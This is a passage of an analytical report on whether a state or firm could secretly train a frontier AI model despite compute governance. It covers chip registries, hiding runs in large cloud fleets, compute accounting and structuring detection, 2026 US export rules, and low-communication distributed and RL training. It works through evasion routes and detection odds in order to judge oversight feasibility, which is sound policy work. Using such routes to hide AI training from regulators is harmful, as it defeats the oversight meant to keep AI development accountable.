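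Nvidia has resisted stronger controls. When policymakers suggested switches for disabling exported chips remotely, the company replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). That worry is reasonable for a chip that can be controlled remotely, but less so for a location check, which only requires the chip to respond to a query. Still, any extra software gives attackers something to probe. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around today's technical safeguards, and this applies to location checks too, especially if the cheater is a state that can take chips apart in a laboratory.

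A registry built on Nvidia's records would also leave out chips that China makes for itself. ChinaTalk estimates these at 904,000 H100e, over half of them from Huawei, based largely on sales information the manufacturers have published. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips for training, so these chips were then a poor substitute for Nvidia's. As they improve, American sales records will cover less of what a Chinese project could use, and a registry could fill the gap only if China disclosed its own foundries' records.

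## Hiding a training run inside a large cloud fleet

A chip registry could confirm that a cloud company still has its chips, but it couldn't show what the chips compute. Anyone who trains in secret at a known data centre doesn't need a hidden building, a disguised power supply or smuggled hardware. Most of the remaining evidence is in the records of the company that runs the site. Whether a government sees those records depends largely on whether the company is being deceived, is taking part or is state-owned.

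### What a provider knows about its customers

A customer who wants to train on rented chips has to tell the provider how many it needs, of what type and for how long. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, list what else providers can record, drawing on earlier work by Heim and colleagues:

| Information | Do providers collect it now? |
|---|---|
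| Number and type of chips, length of the booking | Yes, to reserve the hardware |
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes, to identify the customer |
| Traffic between servers, data entering and leaving, energy use | Yes, to monitor the equipment |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do |
| The customer's code, data and training settings | No, because it would violate the customer's privacy |

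A provider could recognise a large pretraining run without reading anything private, because the run produces weeks of heavy traffic among thousands of servers while very little leaves the cluster. A chatbot's servers, by contrast, send a constant stream of replies to the public. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, since much of it is inference, which is also what a chatbot's servers do.

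Inferring the type of job from such readings is called workload classification. A 2026 study did this using telemetry, the measurements that data-centre equipment reports automatically. The method was highly accurate overall but worked less well when jobs were deliberately disguised.

Cloud providers have the technical means to monitor customers' workloads but generally say that they don't, partly for privacy reasons, according to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. A government normally sees much less. It can photograph a campus or ask the utility for the site's total electricity use, but it gets the bookings, bills and traffic figures only if the provider hands them over or an intelligence service obtains them.

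### A run on 50,000 chips in a fleet of a million

Suppose a cloud provider's fleet has one million H100e, and somebody secretly trains a model on 50,000 of them, or 5 percent. At 40 percent utilisation, the run would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, roughly a third of the compute used to train Grok 4. Matching Grok 4 in the same time would take about 145,000 H100e.

Some real fleets are larger than a million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google's own TPU chips alone come to almost 4 million H100e. The larger the fleet, the less a given run stands out:

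| Fleet (H100e) | Share taken by 50,000 | Share taken by 145,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 25% | 73% |
| 1 million | 5% | 14.5% |
| 4 million | 1.3% | 3.6% |

An outsider who could measure only the fleet's electricity use would probably miss the smaller run. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a million H100s could draw 1,300 MW, not counting cooling, and the run would account for 65 MW of that. Average consumption is usually between 60 and 80 percent of capacity, so two ordinary fleets of this size could differ by 260 MW, four times what the run draws.

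Daily swings in demand provide limited cover for a long training run because they average out. Suppose the fleet's use typically differs from its expected level by five percentage points, independently each day. Over 100 days, the average would typically be within half a point of the expected level (5 ÷ √100 = 0.5), so a run that added five points the whole time would be obvious. But averaging only exposes the run to an observer who knows the expected level. A provider that adds chips and customers every month has no stable expected level, and an outsider could easily attribute the extra five points to growth.

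Slack in the fleet also matters, but chips that are free only at night don't help much, because a big run needs its chips day and night. Little public information exists on how many are free at the busiest hour. *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%* quotes a finding that 17.7 percent of the chips in the company's model marketplace served only 1.35 percent of requests. The same proportion of a million-chip fleet would be 177,000 chips, more than three times the size of the secret run. But one marketplace is a poor guide to a whole fleet, and this kind of slack may be shrinking, since Alibaba responded by pooling its chips.

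Variation in ordinary demand could well hide the run from someone watching the site from outside, but not from the cloud provider, whose booking system would show one customer holding 50,000 chips for 100 days. That is 120 million chip-hours, which would cost $240 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour.

### Adding up the declared uses

Compute accounting is a way for inspectors to check an operator without taking its word for everything. The operator declares its large jobs, and inspectors compare the total with what the chips could have done:

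unexplained FLOP = peak capacity × time × utilisation − declared FLOP

In Baker and colleagues' version, inspectors also have to check that each declared job needed as much computing as the operator said. They could rerun parts of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and estimate the total computing used from sensors such as power meters.

The expected total computation is very sensitive to utilisation. Over 100 days, a million H100s have a peak capacity of about 8.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷, of which the secret run is 1.7 × 10²⁶. An error of two percentage points in utilisation would change the expected total by the same amount, which could hide the whole run or make an honest operator look guilty. Utilisation in language-model runs ranges from 20 to 60 percent, so inspectors would need to know a great deal about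 each job to estimate it that accurately.

Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the open research problems. They also discuss repeated operations. Developers sometimes save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which makes a count of operations based on the size of the model and its dataset too low. Another open problem is how to recognise code and data designed to fool the rerun.

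If inspectors counted chip-hours, they wouldn't need to estimate utilisation, but they would need to know that each chip was doing its declared job. Random spot checks suit this well. If 5 percent of chip-hours are undeclared, a check on a random chip at a random moment has a 5 percent chance of hitting the secret run, and 59 independent checks have a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once. In a fleet of 4 million chips, the same run would take up 1.25 percent of chip-hours, and inspectors would still need only 239 checks for the same chance of hitting it.

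The statistics of compute accounting are easy, but making a single check trustworthy is hard. Either the chip would have to keep a log that its owner can't falsify, or a monitoring device would have to read the traffic between chips. In both cases, the owner must not be able to stop the secret job before the inspector looks. The hardware that Baker and colleagues have in mind isn't secure enough yet.

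### Runs split among accounts or providers

A customer might also divide a run so that no single booking looks large. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. They consider runs cut into consecutive pieces, runs divided among accounts that train in parallel, and runs disguised as some other kind of work. They think detection is probably feasible in all these cases, under five assumptions:

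- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record the measurements described above without reading customers' code.
- Providers verify who their customers are.
- Providers share key facts about large jobs with one another or with a central body, perhaps using anonymous identifiers.
- The developer wants the model within about 18 months. If avoiding detection stretches the run to three years or more, Seferis and Fist count that as success, because the frontier will have moved on.

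Information sharing, which exists only in part today, is the furthest from being in place. Seferis and Fist expect the main obstacle to be political, because American, European and Chinese providers operate under different laws.

Their method first compares each job's total operations, its speed and the traffic between its servers with three limits. Software labels a job "training" if it exceeds all three, "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two, and "non-training" otherwise. They set the limit on total operations low so that the pieces of a divided run still exceed it. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which comes from a 2023 American executive order that President Trump has since revoked, they suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

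The software then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another, as well as those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to reach it within three or four years, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

The limit on speed makes a run much harder to hide, because reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in three years takes an average of about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or around 2,600 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. Cutting the run into shorter pieces doesn't lower that average. Seferis and Fist also point out that disguise can only add activity to a job, and can't reduce the computing that training needs.

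The three limits would produce many false alarms. They would flag a company that serves a popular chatbot from 2,600 H100s, as well as a laboratory running dozens of unrelated experiments. Seferis and Fist accept this because so few customers can afford jobs of that size. The world's 20 million H100e could supply at most about 7,700 such customers at once, and the true number must be far lower because the largest ones use hundreds of thousands of chips each. Inspectors could look into all of them, but they would need a better test than the three limits to decide which ones were training.

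Seferis and Fist support the method by reasoning from the properties of training runs, not by experiment, and note that public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. The method also starts from a customer's identity, so providers must know when several accounts have the same owner. Tan warns that shell companies can obscure common ownership. The data exchanged between parallel jobs under different names might still reveal a connection, but consecutive jobs have much less need to communicate.

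Low-communication training could weaken that remaining link. In the small experiments that Seferis and Fist cite, it cut data exchange about 500-fold. They think even a 1,000-fold cut would leave a large and regular pattern at frontier scale, but they concede the detection method fails if the pieces of a run can train almost independently. The limits would also need regular revision as training methods become more efficient.

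### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Chinese companies' use of foreign clouds gives some idea of how little governments now learn from cloud providers. Until November 2026, American export controls generally let Chinese companies rent the advanced chips they could not freely buy. Tan describes several cases. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

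INF Tech had about 5,750 H100 equivalents (H100e), counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5. Tan considers that far too few to train a new frontier model, but a training run on those chips could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven weeks. Tencent's chips, at about 37,500 H100e, could repeat Grok 4's training run in a little over a year.

Nobody has a reliable total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it somewhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound comes from a series of subtractions:

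| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't rent chips out | 16 million |
| Remove what American frontier developers use | 11 million |
| Remove other chips that are not for rent | 9 million |

The upper bound is the amount that anyone could rent, and King doesn't suggest that Chinese companies rent all of it. The lower bound draws on deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. A simulation by ChinaTalk's analysts gave about 1 million H100e. The two bounds are more than 8 million H100e apart, enough for over 160 runs on 50,000 chips each. The providers may know the real figure, but King is not aware of any that share it with the US government.

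ChinaTalk also estimated demand, and found that China's AI industry uses about 2.8 million H100e. In principle, subtracting what China owns from that total gives what it rents. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China owns about 2 million, which would leave 800,000 rented. But ChinaTalk admits that its demand estimate involves a good deal of guesswork, and a 30 percent error in that estimate would be about as large as the 800,000.

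All this renting was legal, so customers had no particular reason to hide it and providers had no duty to report it. The wide range is therefore evidence that governments weren't collecting the information. It doesn't show that they couldn't have collected it, or that a customer could have hidden a run from a provider that was checking.

### Deceived, complicit and state-owned providers

Regulators have the easiest case when a provider doesn't know what its customer is doing. The provider has accurate records and its own staff look after the machines, so the customer has little control over what a regulator learns by asking the right question. Renting could also expose a foreign project to American intelligence. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and suspects that Chinese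 companies prefer data centres in other countries partly because the US government has less reach there. Tan counts the chance to gather information about Chinese AI development as an argument against banning the rentals.

A complicit provider is a bigger problem because it can leave a customer out of its reports or misdescribe the job. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose chips Nvidia could not all find, is suspected in the United States of smuggling, and also of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Such sales would not be evidence of a secret training run, but the case illustrates how much a regulator depends on the provider's honesty.

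Such a provider still can't control everyone else's records. A regulator can compare the chips the provider bought with the customers it reports, and ask about any chips that seem to have no user. The provider's own engineers might also disclose the run. A run is similarly hard to spot when a developer trains on its own large fleet. At Google, 50,000 H100e would be little more than 1 percent of the company's TPUs.

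If a state owns the fleet, the run only has to be hidden from foreign governments. They would have no reason to trust the booking records, even if they received them. They could see the building and its power supply, but both would look the same with or without the forbidden run. Information-sharing between providers wouldn't help unless the state took part and reported honestly. A rival would need sources inside the programme or inspectors with their own equipment, and that equipment would rely on the same unfinished technology that compute accounting needs. Of the ways to use a known data centre, a state-owned fleet has the best chance of keeping the run secret from another country.

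### American rules at the end of 2026

For years, American export law treated renting out a chip differently from selling it. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal would also have placed obligations on foreign companies that resell American cloud services, according to Rapa and Evans (2024), *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*. BIS doesn't appear to have finalized the rule.

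Congress has not filled the gap either. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote use, including remote use of chips located in the United States. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reports that the bill had passed the House by November 2026, but it was not yet law. A separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. It was introduced in June, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

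The main change came on 19 November 2026, when a rule took effect that, besides adding checks on chip shipments, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to some data centres. A licence is needed if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Sites that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide each application individually.

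"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, which makes the new limit about 760 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, they would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is far below frontier scale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres which share work over a network count as one. Adding up a customer's use across unconnected providers would require something closer to the information-sharing that Seferis and Fist propose.

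The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Somebody therefore has to establish what the chips are being used for as well as who is paying for them. Before the rule, Tan had warned that this kind of distinction would put the burden on providers, and that BIS already struggled to enforce its hardware controls.

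The rule should give American officials a better idea of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. It is much less useful for finding secret training in general, because it depends on where a customer is headquartered. It doesn't require providers to report what American customers train, and because it applies to exports, it seems to leave out Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

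## Spreading one training run over many sites

Heat, permits and equipment orders become less revealing as a site gets smaller. A state's ability to hide a frontier-scale run therefore depends partly on whether twenty or more sites with about 5,000 H100s each can train one model together. The main obstacle is the amount of data the sites would have to exchange, and since 2023 researchers have found ways to greatly reduce it.

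### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, all the groups of chips have to combine their corrections to the model after every batch of data. A full set of corrections is about as big as the model itself, which is 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each. A long run may need hundreds of thousands of these exchanges.

Data centres connect their chips with special networks. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, estimate that links between chips in one server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, and links between servers carry tens of gigabytes a second. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between servers. Messages sent over the internet also take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to arrive, compared with a few millionths of a second inside a data centre.

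Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a study by Jaime Sevilla, works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, sending and receiving one set of corrections would take

2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training took about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last some 5,000 years.

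Faster cables solve only part of the problem. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that every connection adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading data, and that light in a fibre travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Every group of chips also has to wait for the slowest one, so a single bad link or broken chip can hold up the entire run.

### Local copies and averaged updates

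DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It lets the sites work alone most of the time:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a set number of steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site compares its new parameters with the ones it started from and sends out the difference.
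4. The sites average these differences.
5. They use the average to update the shared model, and all of them start again from there.

If θ stands for the shared parameters and θₘ for those of site m after its local steps, the average over M sites is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

The update in the last step also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which gives a much better model than averaging the copies alone. With 500 local steps between exchanges, the sites send 500 times less data in total. Epoch AI reports that the method's inventors used this many steps with only a small loss in performance. Some loss is expected because the copies drift apart while they train separately.

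The original DiLoCo method sends the whole model at once, so the chips sit idle during the exchange unless the links between sites are fast. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and sends one fragment at a time while training continues. But the sites still have to synchronize, and a failure at one can stop them all.

Decoupled DiLoCo removes that requirement. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program, running on ordinary processors, that collects fragments from the sites. It waits briefly for late fragments, then combines whatever has arrived and sends the result back. Fragments from sites that have processed more data get more weight. A site that breaks down can copy the current model from a healthy one and rejoin, while the others keep training.

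### How much bandwidth this saves

Douillard and colleagues calculated the link speeds needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres while keeping the chips computing 95 percent of the time. They split the model into 24 fragments and sent one at each step. The last column below multiplies their figures by 200 to estimate the speeds for a trillion-parameter model, on the simple assumption that the required speed grows in proportion to the model's size.

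| Method | 5 billion parameters, 1-second steps (Gbit/s) | 5 billion parameters, 5-second steps (Gbit/s) | 1 trillion parameters, 5-second steps (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 198 | 40 | 8,000 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit updates | 3.3 | 0.68 | 136 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit updates | 0.84 | 0.17 | 34 |

With one-second steps, the total reduction in required bandwidth is about 236-fold. Sending a twenty-fourth of the model at a time accounts for a factor of 24, and shrinking each number from 16 bits to 4 gives another factor of 4. The remaining factor of about 2.5 presumably comes from sending data while the chips are still computing.

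Developers can shrink the numbers only so far this way. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit updates raised the prediction error by only 0.09 percent, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32 percent, an increase that Douillard and colleagues considered unacceptable.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, got past that limit by sending only the largest changes. Each site sent 64 of every 4,096 values in an update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It stored what it left out and added it to later updates, so little was lost for good. This compression made each update 146 times smaller than a full update at 32-bit precision. The sites also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had shared full updates at every step.

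### What anyone has trained this way

Lidin and colleagues used this method to train Covenant-72B, which they describe as the largest run of its kind. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join over the internet. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, but the organisers accepted updates from at most 20 at a time, and from 17 on average. Participants alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds, so their chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time.

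The connections may have been faster than the paper reports. It gives speeds of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but a compressed update for a model of this size is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading that at 110 megabits a second would take well over two minutes, twice as long as the whole exchange reportedly took. The reported times would fit much better if the speeds were in megabytes a second.

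The table compares Covenant-72B, three other models trained over the internet, and Grok 4. For the internet runs, the FLOP figure is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
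| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Grok 4 | Not public | Not public | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute, and the gap to the newest frontier runs is probably wider. Its total was a little under half of 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest of the proposed training limits. The proposed treaty with that limit would also require monitoring of any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s. Each participant in Covenant-72B used eight B200s, equivalent to about 20 H100s at 2.5 H100e per chip, so all of them would have had to accept monitoring.

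Covenant-72B performs respectably for its size. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much data. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse on several tests of common sense. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two models were trained on different data and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Still, the scores give little sign that training over the internet made the model much worse.

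Avraham and colleagues trained a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, on much less suitable hardware. Most of the 330 contributing machines had consumer graphics cards, and over 40 days machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each machine held only some of the model's layers, so a card with little memory could take part. The run was 63 percent as efficient as one on H100s in a single data centre.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across data centres in four American regions. The links between them ran at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is roughly what existing internet connections between data centres can provide. This was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links, but the full paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because a serious ordinary run would have reserved more bandwidth in advance.

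### Will runs of this kind catch up?

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Their growth seems to have slowed since. A run with 20 times the compute of Consilience would use nearly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than either Covenant-72B or Pluralis-8B, both from 2026.

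Epoch AI thinks bandwidth won't limit these projects for some time, but doubts that they can gather enough chips. It looked at two precedents. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The world's Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, which is what an AI site of about a gigawatt costs. Such a site could train a model with some 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that these projects' networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger than they are today, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

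This forecast is about projects that recruit strangers in public, and it doesn't apply well to a state or a large company. A state that already had 100,000 chips could do without volunteers, but it would need the method to work at a thousand times the scale of Covenant-72B, and nobody has published a test of that. Douillard and colleagues compared models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that the difference from ordinary training shrank as the models grew. That trend is encouraging for larger runs, but a trillion-parameter model would be more than 100 times the size of the largest model in their comparison.

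### Linking a few giant sites

Companies already train across several sites, but for a different reason and on a different scale than a covert project would. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that link a few distant clusters from communities that train over the internet. The covert project that worries Scher and Thiergart would fit neither category, because it would have many small sites under a single owner.

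Cloud companies link sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (Sevilla and Troynikov, 2025) describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. About 4,800 km of dedicated fibre would connect the sites in a ring. In 100 days they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training run.

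Sevilla and Troynikov assume ordinary training, with an exchange after every batch. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, they calculate that each batch would take about 5 seconds to process, and they want each exchange to add no more than 5 percent to that, or a quarter of a second. Light would need 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. The rest of the time goes on sending the data:

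72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

The total is about 0.22 seconds, just within the target. Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But the network would cost only about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the servers.

Nvidia has already tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, and Microsoft plans to link its big AI sites across several regions. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer, said Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. Sevilla and Troynikov nevertheless expect companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get the power, because a network adds points of failure, complicates the engineering and needs permits in many places. According to Epoch AI's *Power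 demands of frontier AI training*, companies still plan to build several multi-gigawatt data centres by 2030.

None of this makes a run harder to find. The smallest of the 23 sites would draw more than twice as much power as a site with 100,000 H100s, and the trenches for thousands of kilometres of fibre would be another clue. But distributed training may make heavy traffic between distant data centres look normal, which would give some cover to a project that used the same connections for something else.

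### What dispersal hides and what it costs

Using many small sites changes the evidence much more. Here is the twenty-site project from Scher and Thiergart next to a single large one:

| | One site | Twenty sites |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at each site | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Server power at each site | 130 MW | 6.5 MW |
| Cost of each site | $5 billion | $250 million |
| Total H100s | 100,000 | 100,000 |
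| Total server power | 130 MW | 130 MW |
| Total cost | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Each building has a twentieth of the heat, power and budget, but the project as a whole needs as many chips as before, and the state has twenty secrets to keep instead of one. If investigators have a 5 percent chance of finding any given site, and the sites are independent, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

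If investigators would find a single large site half the time, splitting the run over twenty small sites helps the state only if each has less than about a 3.4 percent chance of discovery. That figure assumes the sites are independent, and in practice they would not be. The same builders would probably use the same disguise everywhere, so it might work or fail at all twenty, and a contractor or supplier who worked at one site might lead investigators to others.

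Finding one site would show that a state had broken an agreement, but might not stop the training. With Decoupled DiLoCo, a project that lost one of its twenty sites would lose about 5 percent of its capacity and could continue training at the other nineteen.

Using more sites also involves more guards, technicians and local officials. Hardware faults interrupt large runs so often that every site would need someone on hand to make repairs. Dispersal can only increase the number of accomplices, and Baker and colleagues note that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are.

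The loss of efficiency is harder to estimate. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group of chips to eight meant that a run needed 1.5 times as much computing to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the computing needed by 1.5 again, twenty groups would need about 1.8 times as much as one, and 10,000 would need about six times as much. With twenty groups, a 100-day run on 100,000 chips would then last 180 days, or the state would have to find 80,000 more chips and another 100 MW or so to finish on time. These estimates may be too high. A 9-billion-parameter model that Douillard and colleagues trained with eight groups scored 68.0 percent on a set of text tests, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 against 56.2 on tests with images. They saw slightly worse results with sixteen groups, on a smaller model. Twenty sites might therefore need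 anywhere from almost no extra computing to 80 percent more, and a wealthy state might accept even the higher figure.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that splitting a run into pieces below proposed monitoring thresholds looks feasible, but that the cost rises steeply as the run approaches frontier scale.

Newer methods also make it easier to use whatever chips are available. Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo with a simulated day-night cycle in which four times as many chips were available for part of the run. The extra chips cut training time by 38 percent, about the maximum possible, with little or no loss in model quality. With ordinary training, they cut it by only 20 percent. A secret run in a cloud fleet could therefore make better use of chips that are idle at night than ordinary training could. The method also worked with two generations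 of Google's chips in the same run, so a project with a mix of chips would not have to replace them all with a single type.

### Who owns the chips

Heim and Pilz's main reply is that ownership stays concentrated however many buildings are used, and this still holds for companies. Governments could use sales records, or a chip registry if they set one up, to count 100,000 chips just as well across twenty sites as at one.

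The argument that fibre links would be conspicuous now looks weaker. It applies to ordinary training, which would need about 8,000 gigabits a second for the trillion-parameter model in the table above. With 4-bit updates, the same model would need 34 gigabits a second, a tiny fraction of what a single MAREA-sized cable carries, so a project might not have to lay any new long-distance cable. Reinforcement learning, which needs fewer updates between sites, could reduce the traffic further.

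Dispersal would help a state most if it had stockpiled chips before anyone was counting them, because the main evidence left would then be twenty modest buildings and their staff.

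## Reinforcement learning and inference-heavy training

Low-communication pretraining reduces the data that distant sites have to exchange. Reinforcement learning (RL) requires them to exchange even less, and leading developers now get much of their progress from it. A project that relied on RL would not necessarily need fewer chips, but it could more easily use scattered ones, and at a known data centre it might look like an ordinary AI service.

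### Attempts, scores and updates

An RL run repeats four steps:

1. Copies of the model attempt a batch of tasks.
2. A checker scores each attempt, for example by running the code the model wrote against a set of tests.
3. A learner, usually on separate chips, adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.
4. The learner sends the new parameters to the copies, which start on the next batch.

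The usual method makes several attempts at each task and compares them with one another. In its simplest form,

advantage of an attempt = its score − the average score of its group

If 4 out of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. If all 16 pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attempts provide no training signal.

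Most of the chips work on attempts, even though learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. One reason is that a model generates one token at a time, so its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Another is that developers throw away many attempts, including the groups with identical scores. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that attempts took 4.5 times as much computing as learning. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model trained with 44 servers for attempts and 16 for learning.

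The copies don't need to communicate with one another, and each sends back little more than text. The only large transfer is the new parameters, which can arrive slowly because attempts by a slightly outdated model are still useful. In a test on a small model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that training worked just as well when the attempts came from a version up to four steps old.

The transfer can also be much smaller than the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that RL usually changes parameters so little that most of the changes disappear when the learner rounds the parameters to 16 bits. Sending only the parameters that still differ cut the data more than 100-fold in a run over the public internet. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a similar system that sends about 1 percent of the parameters to a mix of newer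 and older Nvidia chips in several regions.

### Why it resembles serving customers

Generating RL attempts is the same work as answering customers' requests, and developers often use the same equipment for both. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models, describes a single fleet of machines that handles customers' requests, internal use, automated tests and RL attempts. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, generates RL attempts through the same service its customers use.

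The power signal is also weaker. In pretraining, the chips all stop at once, which makes their power draw pulse. Copies of the model that work independently don't need to stop together, so only the learner's chips would still draw power in pulses.

RL training probably still differs from serving customers in some ways. Customers' demand rises and falls over the day, while Senghaas and colleagues kept a constant number of attempts running. A chatbot sends its answers to many people, whereas an RL fleet sends its attempts to one learner and keeps receiving new parameters. The provider could see these differences in its traffic records, but they would be harder to see if the developer mixed both kinds of work in one fleet.

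### Distributed runs so far

| Model | Date | Parameters | Started from | Where the attempts ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32 billion | QwQ-32B | Volunteers' machines in many places |
| INTELLECT-3 | December 2025 | 106 billion | GLM-4.5-Air | One cluster |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | 1.04 trillion | Kimi K2.5 | Clusters in the US and Europe |

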